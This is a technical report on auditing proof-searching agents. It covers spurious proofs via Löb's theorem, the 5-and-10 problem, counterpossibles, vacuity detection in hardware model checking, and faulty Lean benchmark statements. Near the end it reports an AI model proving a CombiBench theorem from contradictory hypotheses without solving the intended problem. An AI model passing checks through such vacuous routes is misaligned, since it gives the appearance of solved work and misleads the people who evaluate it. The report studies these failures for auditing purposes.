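# Auditing whether a formal agent's correct decision rested on a legitimate reason

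## Agents that decide by proof, and what an auditor of them can see

A proof-searching agent is a computer program that chooses what to do by searching for mathematical proofs about what each available action leads to. It has the source code of the world it acts in, and it takes the action with the best proved outcome. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety that studies idealized decision-makers mathematically, have worked with such programs since about 2010. Nobody uses them for practical decisions, but they are attractive to study because everything about them can be inspected, including the code, the proof and the choice.

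Even so, the reason for a choice can be hard to identify. Suppose two agents face the same options and both take the best one. One worked out what each action leads to and compared the results. The other acted on a logically valid proof that would have supported any conclusion about the action it rejected. Whether an observer can tell them apart depends on what the observer can examine and on what makes a reason for acting a good one, which is the harder question.

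The people who designed these agents raised the worry themselves. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) ends by noting that a small change to the world could leave an agent choosing "the correct action due to a spurious proof instead of the natural one". (cousin_it is the forum name of Vladimir Slepnev. UDT is updateless decision theory, which these agents were meant to make precise.) A spurious proof is a valid proof about an action, but it does not reflect what would happen if the agent took that action.

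### The world program and the agent program

The basic design comes from an earlier cousin_it post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), which builds on ideas of Vladimir Nesov, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It has two deterministic programs. The agent program, A, returns a number that represents an action. The world program, U, calls A somewhere in its code and returns a number that represents how good the outcome is. A has access to the source code of both programs. The problem is to write A so that U returns as high a number as possible, for many different worlds that A's programmer has not seen.

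Ordinary decision theory treats the outcome as a function of the action, so an agent can evaluate each action and choose the best. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent A inside its world U has no such function. U takes no input, and A's action is a single fact about U. Proof avoids this problem because A can derive what follows from the sentence "A() = 5" without being able to set A() to 5.

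Soares and Fallenstein (2015) emphasize in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that the method has the further advantage that nobody has to mark where the agent sits in the world. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box only if it foresees that the agent will take that box alone and leave a second box holding $1,000. In cousin_it's version, the predictor is another call to A inside U. Short proofs then show that taking one box implies $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000, so the agent takes one.

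### What Peano arithmetic can prove

The agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, and numbers can encode these strings, so claims about what a program returns or whether a sentence has a proof become claims about numbers. Logicians write □S for "PA proves S", and □S is itself a sentence of arithmetic.

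The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers. But some true sentences, such as the sentence that PA is consistent, have no proof in PA.

The sentences relevant to the agent's decision have the form "A() = a implies U() = u", which this report calls action-outcome implications. Here "implies" means material implication, which is weaker than the everyday "if". "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If A returns 10, for example, then "A() = 5 implies U() = 5" is true, and so are "A() = 5 implies U() = 0" and "A() = 5 implies U() = 1,000,000". An implication that is true only because its "if" part is false is called empty, or vacuous.

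*In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) argues that such results look absurd only because readers misread "lawlike" sentences, which state regularities over many events. That may be right for ordinary language, but it helps little here, because "A() = 5" is about a single computation with a single result, not a regularity over many events.

By a related rule, the principle of explosion, any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a theory proves both P and not-P. P implies "P or Q" for any Q, and not-P rules out P, which leaves Q. So if PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it can also prove any claim about what follows if the agent does take it. For example, once PA proves A() ≠ 5, it also proves "A() = 5 implies U() = u" for every u.

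One more piece of logic is needed. Löb's theorem concerns sentences of the form "if S is provable, then S". Since PA proves only truths, every such sentence is true, and one might expect PA to prove them all. It does not. Löb showed that PA proves "if S is provable, then S" only when it already proves S:

If PA ⊢ □S → S, then PA ⊢ S.

The sign ⊢ means "proves". PA can also prove a version of the theorem about itself: □(□S → S) → □S.

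Löb's theorem applies to agents that act on proofs. Let S be a sentence about what the agent does and what results. Sometimes finding a proof of S would cause the agent to act in a way that makes S true. PA can prove this from the agent's code, which gives □S → S, and by Löb's theorem PA then proves S. Spurious proofs can arise this way.

### The choice between $5 and $10

The standard test case is almost insultingly easy. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only the money counts.

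```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():
    for each action a in {5, 10}:
        go through the proofs in PA, shortest first, up to a fixed length
        at the first proof of "A() = a implies U() = u", for any u:
            store the pair (a, u) and go on to the next action
    return the action whose stored outcome is largest
```

(A complete program also needs a default for the case where the search finds nothing.)

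The agent starts with action 5 and assumes A() = 5. The first test in U fails, because 5 is not 10. The second succeeds, and U returns 5. This is a short proof of "A() = 5 implies U() = 5", so the agent stores the pair (5, 5). For action 10, the agent assumes A() = 10. The first test succeeds, U returns 10, and the agent stores (10, 10). Ten is more than five, so A returns 10 and receives $10.

Both proofs used only the code of U and the assumption about the action, not the code of A, which is why they are the proofs the designer had in mind. But once A has returned 10, the implication stored for action 5 has a false "if" part, so it is true for a trivial reason as well as for the reason the agent found. The same implication with $0 or a million dollars in place of $5 is also true. An auditor therefore can't tell how the agent arrived at the stored pairs by checking whether they are true.

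The pair for the action taken is more reliable. If PA proves "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" and A returns 10, then U returns 10, because the agent makes the "if" part true by acting. A commenter under cousin_it's 2010 post pointed out that this guarantee covers only the outcome of the chosen action, not what would have followed from the other one. The commenter doubted that asking what would have followed had any clear meaning beyond the fact that the search had found a certain theorem.

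cousin_it's original agent differs slightly from the one above, in that it collects every proof it can find and acts on the largest outcome among them. That gives it some protection. If such an agent could derive a contradiction from "A() = 5", it could also derive a payoff of a million dollars from it, given room for a slightly longer proof. It would then take the $5 on the strength of that proof, and PA would have proved something false. An agent that settles for the first proof about each action has no such argument on its side, and the order of its search begins to matter.

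### Correct, valid, sound and legitimate

Four different things can be in order when an agent decides well, and praise for one of them easily passes for praise of another.

An action is correct if no other available action would have led to a better outcome. In the world above, an auditor can check this by replacing the calls to A inside U with the constant 5, then with the constant 10, and running U each time. When a commenter asked what proof search adds to this, cousin_it conceded that it adds little in such simple worlds. Proof search helps when U contains a differently written program that provably returns the same value as A, because replacing only the visible calls to A would miss that program.

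A proof is valid if each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A machine can check this, and the check doesn't depend on what the proof is for. A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences, and PA is sound for the natural numbers.

The remaining property is a legitimate reason, meaning a comparison of actions that derives each outcome from how the world responds to that action. The two proofs in the $5 and $10 case meet this description. Legitimacy has no agreed formal definition, and the other three properties do not guarantee it. A sound theory can supply a valid proof of an empty implication, and an agent that acts on that proof may still take the best action.

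Another comment on the 2010 post shows that an agent can choose badly even when the sentences it relies on are true. In its example, a world pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent has a module that estimates the probability of logical sentences, and the module assigns 99% to "action 1 implies an outcome of 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies an outcome of 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and receives 5. Both sentences are then true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1, which makes its "if" part false. A score for accuracy would give the module full marks, even though the agent relied on its estimates and received 995 less than it could have.

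### Asking about the action not taken

If a deterministic agent A returns 10, then A() = 10 is a fact of arithmetic, just as 2 + 2 = 4 is, and it is logically impossible for the same code to return 5. It is therefore odd to ask what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise, even though that question would be a natural way to define a legitimate reason.

Philosophers call an "if it had been" sentence with an impossible first part a counterpossible. The standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, evaluates "if P had been so, Q would have been so" by checking whether Q holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which P holds. If P is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the sentence is trivially true whatever Q is. Kocurek (2021), in *Counterpossibles*, compares this to an office without zebras, where it is trivially true that all the zebras in the office are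 wearing pants. Lewis was content with the result: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" The account is inadequate for an auditor because it makes every such sentence true, so an agent's estimate of $5 for the rejected action is no better than an estimate of $0.

Kocurek's survey finds no consensus. Some counterpossibles seem false, such as "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger." Vacuists side with Lewis and explain away this appearance, while nonvacuists trust it. Nonvacuists usually add impossible worlds to the account, and must then explain what makes one impossible world closer to ours than another. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) accepts impossible worlds and proposes sorting them into layers, arguing that earlier systems gave them too little internal structure.

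Decision theorists have not solved this problem either. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the theory of counterfactual reasoning they needed did not yet exist, and asked which laws of logic an algorithm would violate if it returned something other than what it returns. Kocurek is more hopeful in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. People rarely know their own decision procedure, so for them "if my procedure had recommended something else" can mean "if I had had a different procedure", which is possible. This reading may not be available to an artificial agent that knows its source code. Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved even for such an agent, but leaves open which existing account solves it best.

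*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* would change the question by supposing that if the agent had acted differently, it would have had different source code. This supposition is at least coherent. In the comments, a critic objected that a world where the agent has different code may differ from ours in many other respects, in which case its payoffs are a poor guide to the decision at hand. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a related approach, in which an agent that considers an action it has no chance of taking infers that it must be in a different universe from the actual one. The critic's objection seems to apply there as well.

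The agent can reason usefully from "A() = 5" because it has not yet worked out that A() = 10. An auditor usually knows the action already, so every implication that starts from a different action is trivially true. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 paper, a program always returns Low, in a world where the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. A proof-searching procedure asked to name the best action for this program may answer Med, because PA proves that the program does not return Med and hence that returning Med implies a payoff of 3. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the procedure avoids this mistake when the program it evaluates is itself, but an auditor who reasons the same way from outside can still make it.

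### What an auditor may have

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that investigators' access determines what they can conclude and how confidently. They distinguish three kinds of access. Black-box access covers inputs, outputs and other visible behaviour. Grey-box access adds material such as logs, prompts and records of tool use. White-box access includes a model's trained weights and the data and process that produced them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) asks auditors to report what they left out and why, including cases where the company denied them access.

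Those categories suit trained models. For a proof-searching agent the useful divisions fall in slightly different places:

- The action alone. Together with the code of U this may be enough to establish that the action was correct. It cannot separate two agents that did the same thing.
- The source code of the agent. This shows in what order the agent searches, what it does on finding a proof, and whether it has a safeguard such as the chicken rule, an instruction to take at once any action that the agent proves it will not take. Because the agent is deterministic, the code in principle fixes everything else on this list, but recovering the rest means repeating a search whose cost grows exponentially with the length of the proofs.
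- The proof the agent found. An auditor can recheck its validity line by line, and can also look at what it draws on: the way U responds to an action, or some fact about which action A will take.
- The power to run the agent again on altered problems. The auditor changes a payoff, say, and sees whether the decision changes with it. This calls for no understanding of the proof, although a changed U is also a changed subject for the agent's reasoning, and the new run may turn up a proof of quite another kind.
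- Access to the internal computation. In a proof-searching agent this is a record of the search, with the stored pairs and the order in which the agent reached them. A trained neural network has no line of code in which it compares its options, so an auditor has to work from the numerical activity inside the network, or from whatever reasoning the model writes out before its answer.

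## How a correct action can rest on an empty proof

The agent that chose between $5 and $10 did well because the first proofs it reached used only the code of U. If it had first reached a proof of "A() = 10 implies U() = 0", it would have taken the $5. That choice would have made the implication true, because its "if" part, A() = 10, would be false. Researchers call this the 5-and-10 problem.

Fallenstein explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that not every agent that acts on proofs runs this risk. Some agents act as soon as they prove that an action reaches a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7. They rely only on an implication about the action they take, which is the reliable kind, as in the $5 and $10 case. An agent that compares actions also relies on an implication about an action it rejects. This includes a cautious agent that takes a fallback action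 unless it can prove that another action does better. If the fallback is to take the $10 and the agent proves that doing so yields $1, it takes the $5, and the implication about the fallback becomes true because the agent did not take the $10.

This shows only that a bad proof would be consistent with the agent's behaviour, not that PA has such a proof or that an agent would find it.

### A searcher that looks for one sentence

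cousin_it settled the matter in 2012 with an agent that does not search for proofs itself. A separate program, Q, hands it a proof, and the agent checks the proof and acts on it.

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    return 10

A(P):
    check whether P validly proves two claims, for some action a and number u:
        claim 1: "A(Q()) = a implies U() = u"
        claim 2: "if A(Q()) is anything other than a, U() is at most u"
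    if P proves both: return a
    if not: choose in some other way
```

A's standard looks strict because the proof has to establish both what taking action a yields and that doing anything else yields no more. No proof is long enough to contain a statement about A run on that same proof, so the proof refers instead to Q, the program that produces it.

Everything now depends on Q, which goes through all possible proofs looking for a proof of one sentence, X:

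X: A(Q()) = 1 implies U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 implies U() ≤ 5.

(X mentions Q, and Q's code contains X. A standard programming technique called quining makes such loops possible.) The part of X about other actions looks plainly wrong, because U pays 10 whenever A returns anything but 1. PA proves X all the same:

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Q goes through every proof, so it reaches a proof of X and returns it.
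3. A receives this proof. It is valid and has the required form, with a = 1 and u = 5, so A returns 1.
4. U therefore returns 5.
5. X is now true. Its claim about action 1 holds because A returned 1 and U returned 5. Its claim about other actions holds because A took no other action, which makes the "if" part false.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use nothing but the code of the three programs, so PA can carry them out. This gives PA ⊢ □X → X.
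7. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ X.

So the supposition in step 1 is correct. Q finds a proof of X, A returns 1, and the agent receives $5 when $10 was available. A checked the proof properly and the proof contains no error, but the claim that other actions yield at most $5 is an empty implication.

cousin_it concludes that a guarantee of validity is not enough to make a proof searcher safe to rely on, since valid arguments can lead an agent to arbitrary actions. One might reply that Q is rigged, and that nobody would build a searcher that looks only for X. But a searcher can behave this badly by accident. Suppose the branch of U that returns 10 first runs a long and complicated computation. The natural proof that action 2 is best has to follow the computation to its end, so it becomes longer. The Löb argument never touches that branch, so the spurious proof stays about the same length. A programmer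 might reasonably tell the searcher to start with the actions that are likely to have short proofs, and the searcher might then return the spurious one.

### The correct action for the wrong reason

cousin_it then changes one number in this world. The long computation now ends in 0 instead of 10, so action 1 pays 5, action 2 pays 0, and action 1 is correct.

X now has a natural proof, which consists of following the computation to its end, finding that U returns 0, and noting that 0 is no more than 5. But this proof is still long and the spurious one is still short, so the agent may take action 1 because of the spurious proof.

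An auditor who checks this decision will find that the action is correct, the proof is valid, and the sentence it proves describes the world accurately, since action 1 yields 5 and the alternative yields less. But the proof doesn't use the long branch's payoff, so the same seven steps would have gone through if that branch had returned 10. The agent did well only because that payoff happened to be low.

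### A fixed list of outcomes

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies a second model, which has no separate searcher. For each action, the agent tries a list of possible outcomes in order and stores the first one it can prove.

```
A():
    for each action i:
        for each outcome u, in the order listed for action i:
            if PA proves "A() = i implies U() = u":
                store the pair (i, u) and go on to the next action
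    return the action whose stored outcome is largest
        (in a tie, the highest-numbered one)
```

No real program could run the line "if PA proves", so Benson-Tilsen gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given sentence has a proof in PA. With the oracle, the agent finds a proof whenever one exists.

In this simple world, each action i has a true payoff, uᵢ, that depends only on the action, not on how the agent chose it. PA can prove "A() = i implies U() = uᵢ" for every action. A natural proof is therefore always available, and the agent can go wrong only by stopping at some other outcome first.

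For each action i, the agent stores either the true outcome uᵢ or fᵢ, the first outcome on its list for that action (Benson-Tilsen, Lemma 4.1). Suppose PA proves "A() = i implies U() = v" for some v other than uᵢ. PA also proves the same sentence with uᵢ in place of v. U cannot return two different numbers, so PA proves that the agent does not take action i. But then PA proves every implication that starts from "A() = i", including the one with fᵢ, so the agent stops at the top of its list and stores fᵢ.

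The order of the rest of the list therefore doesn't matter. PA can also prove the lemma for each particular action, so it can serve as a step in a Löb argument about the agent.

### Three agents in one world

Suppose action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10, and agents break ties in favor of action 2. The three agents below differ only in which outcomes they try to prove first, and each is named after those outcomes. For example, Agent 1-0 first tries to prove that action 1 yields 1 and that action 2 yields 0.

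Agent 0-0 tries 0 first for both actions. For this agent PA proves A() ≠ 1:

1. Suppose PA proves A() ≠ 1.
2. PA then proves every implication that starts from "A() = 1", so the agent stores 0, the first outcome it tries, for action 1.
3. For action 2 the agent stores either 10 or 0, by Lemma 4.1.
4. Both numbers are at least 0, and ties go to action 2, so the agent takes action 2. Hence A() ≠ 1.
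5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4, which gives PA ⊢ □(A() ≠ 1) → A() ≠ 1.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A() ≠ 1.

The agent therefore stores 0 for action 1, although that action pays 5. The oracle would also have confirmed 5, or a million, but the agent queried 0 first. For action 2 it stores the true 10. It could store 0 there only if PA proved A() ≠ 2, and PA proves no falsehoods. The agent compares 10 with 0 and takes action 2, which is correct.

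This success depends on the tie rule and has little to do with the payoffs. If ties went to action 1, the same argument would prove A() ≠ 2 instead. The agent would store 0 for action 2 and 5 for action 1, so it would take the $5.

Agent 1-0 goes wrong even with the original tie rule. Suppose PA proves A() ≠ 2. The agent then stores 0 for action 2 and either 5 or 1 for action 1. Both are more than 0, so it takes action 1, which makes A() ≠ 2 true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() ≠ 2 outright, and the agent takes $5 after comparing it with a supposed $0. The corresponding argument against action 1 fails. If PA proved A() ≠ 1, the agent would store 1 for action 1, but Lemma 4.1 doesn't determine whether it would store 10 or 0 for action 2, so we can't conclude which action it would take.

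For Agent 20-20 both arguments fail. If PA proved A() ≠ 2, the agent would store 20 for action 2 and either 5 or 20 for action 1. It would then take action 2, so PA would have proved a falsehood. PA therefore has no such proof, and the agent stores the true payoff of 10 for action 2. If PA proved A() ≠ 1, the agent would store 20 for action 1, which beats 10, and take action 1, so again PA would have proved a falsehood. Without either proof, the agent gets a "no" when it asks about 20 and works down each list to the true payoff.

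| Agent | What PA proves about the choice | Stored for action 1 | Stored for action 2 | Action taken | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0 | A() ≠ 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 1-0 | A() ≠ 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 20-20 | neither | 5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Agents 0-0 and 20-20 act identically and receive the same payoff, but only Agent 20-20 has a legitimate reason. It compares 10 with 5, and both numbers come from how U responds to the two actions. Agent 0-0 compares 10 with a number from the top of its own list.

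In this case an auditor could tell the two apart by comparing the stored pairs with the true payoffs, because the stored 0 differs from the true payoff of 5. That check does not work in general. If an agent tries 5 first for both actions, the argument for Agent 0-0 applies with 5 in place of 0, so PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, and the agent stores 5 for that action. The number is correct, but the agent would also have stored 5 if the true payoff of action 1 had been 3.

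A programmer who simply lists the possible outcomes in increasing order from zero will produce Agent 0-0, so it is not an unusual case. In this world, whenever f₁ is no larger than 10 and no larger than f₂, PA proves that the agent does not take action 1. All such agents take the correct action, and for the action they reject, they store whatever number they tried first.

### Which action the agent takes in general

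Benson-Tilsen extends these results to any finite number of actions with two definitions. In both, "beats" means "is larger, or is equal and wins the tie".

Action k dominates action i if uₖ and fₖ are both greater than fᵢ. If PA proved that the agent does not take a dominated action i, the agent would store fᵢ for it. By Lemma 4.1, the agent stores either uₖ or fₖ for action k. Both are greater than fᵢ, so the agent would not take action i, which is the step required for the Löb argument.

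An action is safe if it dominates every action with a better true payoff and no action with a worse true payoff dominates it. By Theorem 4.5, there is always exactly one safe action, and the agent takes it. One half of the proof shows that the agent cannot take an unsafe action. If it did, PA would prove by a Löb argument that it does not, which would be false. The other half shows that two actions cannot both be safe.

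In the example, action 2 has the better payoff, so the choice depends on whether action 1 dominates it. Dominance requires 5 > f₂ and f₁ > f₂. Agent 1-0 meets both conditions and takes action 1. Agent 0-0 fails the second, because 0 is not greater than 0. Agent 20-20 fails both.

An auditor who knows the payoffs, the first outcomes and the tie rule can therefore work out the action without an oracle. But the theorem predicts only the action, and it predicts the same one for Agents 0-0 and 20-20. Benson-Tilsen also proves that starting every list at or above the highest possible outcome is the only order that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs, and compares this to the chicken rule.

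### What PA must prove about the search

Each of these Löb arguments infers from the existence of a proof that the agent acts on it. This inference is safe for Q because Q searches only for X, and for Benson-Tilsen's agent because it uses an oracle and a fixed list. It is not guaranteed for an agent that reads through proofs one at a time. If PA proves A() ≠ 10, it also proves "A() = 10 implies U() = u" for every u, and the agent acts on whichever version it finds first.

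Benson-Tilsen marks the steps where the usual informal argument for the 5-and-10 problem assumes that the agent will find a particular proof. These steps cannot hold for every agent. If they did, swapping the two bills in the argument would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. The argument works only if PA can prove that the agent would find a proof of the $0 version before a proof of any other version. Benson-Tilsen infers that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous for an agent.

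A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, uses the same gap to object to the whole argument. On one reading, the agent must prove that no rival proof comes earlier in its search, and according to the post it has no apparent way to do so. On the other, the agent looks only for one particular sentence. The Löb argument then works, but an agent built that way could never have taken more than $5, so its failure is unsurprising.

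The objection applies to cousin_it's Q, which looks for one particular sentence. It is weaker against Benson-Tilsen's agent, which treats every outcome on its lists alike and still takes the $5 if the lists begin with 1 and 0. An agent that Demski and Garrabrant describe falls in between. It looks for proofs of sentences of the form "A() = 5 implies U() = x, and A() = 10 implies U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10 by default. Every proof that stops the search leads to the same action, so no other proof can interfere. Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", since the agent treats the two bills differently only in its choice of default.

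In an ordinary proof search, the agent's choice depends on the order of the proofs. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, where taking one box pays more than taking both. Imagine a proof system that lists only true sentences but puts "taking one box implies $0" and "taking both implies $1,000" at the top. An agent that reads from the top takes both boxes, which makes the sentence about one box vacuously true. Nesov concludes that a proof system must be "natural" in some sense as well as correct, so that proofs based on how the world works come before the spurious ones.

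### Searching with a length limit

A program without an oracle has to stop searching somewhere, and one might hope that a limit on the length of proofs would block Löb's theorem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that it does not. Write □ₖS for "S has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a sentence about the number k. Critch proves that if

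PA ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is some threshold beyond which PA proves p(k) for every k. The function f sets the length limit. It has to grow somewhat faster than the logarithm of k, by a margin that depends on how much longer proofs become when numbers encode them.

Critch's own example is a pair of identical programs, each of which cooperates only if it finds a proof of limited length that the other will cooperate. Both cooperate once the limit is large enough, even though it seems that each must wait for the other until both reach the limit. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch writes that infinite computing resources "are not to blame for the weirdness".

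The theorem also covers Demski and Garrabrant's agent. Let p(k) be the sentence that, for an agent with limit k, taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 0. If the agent finds a proof of p(k) within its limit, it takes the $5, which makes p(k) true. So the agent always takes the $5 when k is above some threshold. A very low limit prevents this, but only because the agent then finds no proofs and falls back on its default.

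Searching the shortest proofs first works better. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that does this and accepts any proofs about its actions takes the $10 in the simple world, because the natural proofs are very short. Nesov shows that if the natural proofs have length at most L, only a spurious proof no longer than L can mislead such an agent, because it will have decided by the time it has searched all proofs of that length. Combining such a spurious proof with the natural proof for the same action would give a proof, only a few steps longer than 2L, that the agent does not take that action. The agent can use a bounded form of the chicken rule to look for that proof before it decides.

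This protection weakens as the world becomes harder to predict. Demski and Garrabrant consider replacing U with a more complicated program that provably does the same thing. The more complicated the program, the longer the natural proofs, while the spurious ones hardly grow, as in cousin_it's world with the long computation. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example of the worst case, in which a wrong implication has a short proof and the intuitively right one has no proof within the agent's limit.

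A programmer can't tell from the code of U where to set the limit, so cousin_it calls it a magic constant in the 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. In the comments, cousin_it adds that someone could alter a proof system to make some proofs longer than others, so that the agent falls into a Löb argument. Any proof that a length-limited agent behaves well would therefore have to rely on the exact order in which the agent goes through proofs, and "we have no idea how to talk formally about such things".

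## How model checkers and proof assistants detect empty truths

Hardware engineers dealt with empty implications well before anyone wrote a proof-searching agent. In the 1990s they began to verify chip designs with model checkers, programs that take a finite description of a system and check whether a property holds on every path the system can follow. If the property fails, the tool produces a counterexample, which is a path that violates the property. If it holds, most tools produce nothing to inspect. Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, describe a growing awareness that engineers should be suspicious of a pass as well, because the system description or the property may contain a mistake.

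### Requests that never come

The standard example is the property that every request is eventually followed by a grant:

AG(request → AF grant)

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "on every path from here, sooner or later". Suppose the system never sends a request. The "if" part is false at every point, so the property holds, and would hold with any other signal in place of "grant". Engineers call this antecedent failure. Such a pass is no evidence of how the system treats requests, just as an empty implication about a rejected action is no evidence of what that action would have led to.

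Beer and colleagues, who verified hardware at IBM, reported in 1997 that typically about 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the description of the design's environment. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004), in *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?*, restate the definition that came out of this work, which says that a property is vacuous in one of its parts if that part does not affect whether the property holds in the given system. In the system without requests, the property is vacuous in "grant".

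Beer and colleagues also wanted a tool to back up a genuine pass with an interesting witness. For this property, the witness is a path that satisfies it and contains a request, so the engineer can look at the request and the grant that follows.

### Replacing a part and checking again

To show that a part has no influence, a tool would in principle have to replace it with every possible formula and check each result. Kupferman and Vardi's method needs only one replacement per part, because it uses the part's polarity. A part is positive if it stands under an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd. "P implies Q" means "not P, or Q", so P is negative and Q is positive.

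Making a positive part true at more points can only help the property to hold. The hardest replacement for the property to survive is therefore "false", and if it survives that one, it survives them all. For a negative part the hardest replacement is "true". This gives a simple procedure:

1. Check the property. Suppose it holds.
2. Pick a part and work out its polarity.
3. Replace a positive part with "false" or a negative part with "true".
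4. Check the new property. If it still holds, the original property is vacuous in that part. If it fails, the part matters.
5. Do the same for the other parts.

For requests and grants, the replacements give two new properties:

| Part replaced | Replacement | What the new property amounts to | When it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| grant | false | no request ever occurs | the system never sends a request |
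| request | true | from every point, a grant eventually follows | the system keeps issuing grants, requested or not |

The same check can supply the witness. If the system sends requests, the property in the first row fails, and the counterexample is a path that contains a request. The original property holds on every path, so this path is an interesting witness.

Gurfinkel and Chechik also apply the idea to properties that fail. They add a check that replaces part of the property with the easiest value to satisfy, which is "true" for a positive part. If the property still fails, that part had nothing to do with the failure, which may be the result of a typing error.

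### Where the definitions disagree

Beer and colleagues covered only a limited class of properties and interpreted vacuity narrowly. Kupferman and Vardi's definition is stronger because it requires every part of the property to affect the result. For example, a system might issue a grant every ten steps, whether or not anyone has requested one. Requests do occur, and a grant follows each one. But the property in the second row of the table also holds, so the original property is vacuous in "request". Engineers might disagree about whether this is a design fault, since the system does exactly what the property requires.

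A part that occurs more than once causes a different problem. "b implies b" is true whatever b is, so it is vacuous in b under a definition that replaces both occurrences with the same formula. A tool that replaces one occurrence at a time can reach a different result. Replacing the first with "true" turns the property into "b always holds", and replacing the second with "false" turns it into "b never holds". If b is sometimes true and sometimes false in the system, both versions fail, and the tool reports that both occurrences matter. Gurfinkel and Chechik choose to treat such occurrences as separate parts.

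Testing one part at a time can also overstate vacuity. If a and b are both true, "a or b" is vacuous in a, because b is enough to make it true, and vacuous in b, because a is enough. It is not vacuous in both together, since replacing both with "false" makes it fail. Gurfinkel and Chechik therefore introduce mutual vacuity, which concerns sets of parts that a tool can replace all at once without changing the result.

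In contrast to all of these definitions, Namjoshi (2004), in *An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking*, treats vacuity as a fault in the justification for the model checker's verdict, and argues that definitions based on the formula alone are too broad. The model checker automatically produces a proof, and Namjoshi's method examines only that proof. This takes less computation than the earlier methods, which need either several runs of the model checker or a much longer formula.

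The two approaches can give different results for the system that grants every ten steps. A proof might show that the property holds at some states because there is no request and at the others because a grant follows, which uses both parts of the property. A test on the formula flags the property anyway, because another proof could have ignored requests, but a test on the proof need not flag it. The proof test is closer to what an auditor of a proof-searching agent wants, because it shows whether the checker relied on a trivial reason, while the formula tests show only whether one was available.

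### What Lean's kernel certifies

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which mathematicians and AI systems write theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement captures the problem its writer had in mind. Bugs in the checking software can occasionally let a bad proof through, but an empty theorem can pass even when the software works correctly.

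Their clearest example comes from an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean. It concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive whole number n. The solver must prove that at least n different finite words are "ubiquitous", meaning each appears in the infinite word preceded by a, preceded by b, followed by a, and followed by b. To express that N is minimal, the Lean version assumed that no natural number smaller than N is a period.

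In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0 is a period of every word, because shifting a word by zero places changes nothing. The assumption therefore requires 0 not to be a period, which is impossible. An AI model found this contradiction and derived the result from it in a few lines, without proving anything about ubiquitous words. The kernel correctly accepted the proof. The mistake was in the statement, and requiring the smaller number to be greater than 0 fixed it.

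Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in five widely used Lean benchmarks, using automated programs to examine each statement. One program looks for vacuous theorems by trying to prove that their hypotheses contradict each other. Another looks for counterexamples by trying small concrete values. Across 13 released versions of the benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in all, the programs produced 4,833 findings. Most of these are warnings about arithmetic that behaves unexpectedly in Lean, where 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and dividing by 0 gives 0.

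Only 398 findings come with a machine-checked certificate that something is wrong. Half of those, 199, are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. An axiom is a statement accepted without proof, so a solver can cite it. Another 79 are counterexamples. The published breakdown doesn't count vacuous theorems separately, and the 13 versions overlap heavily, so none of these figures measures how often statements are vacuous. The audit does show that empty statements get into benchmarks that researchers rely on, and that a program can find some of them without anyone writing a proof.

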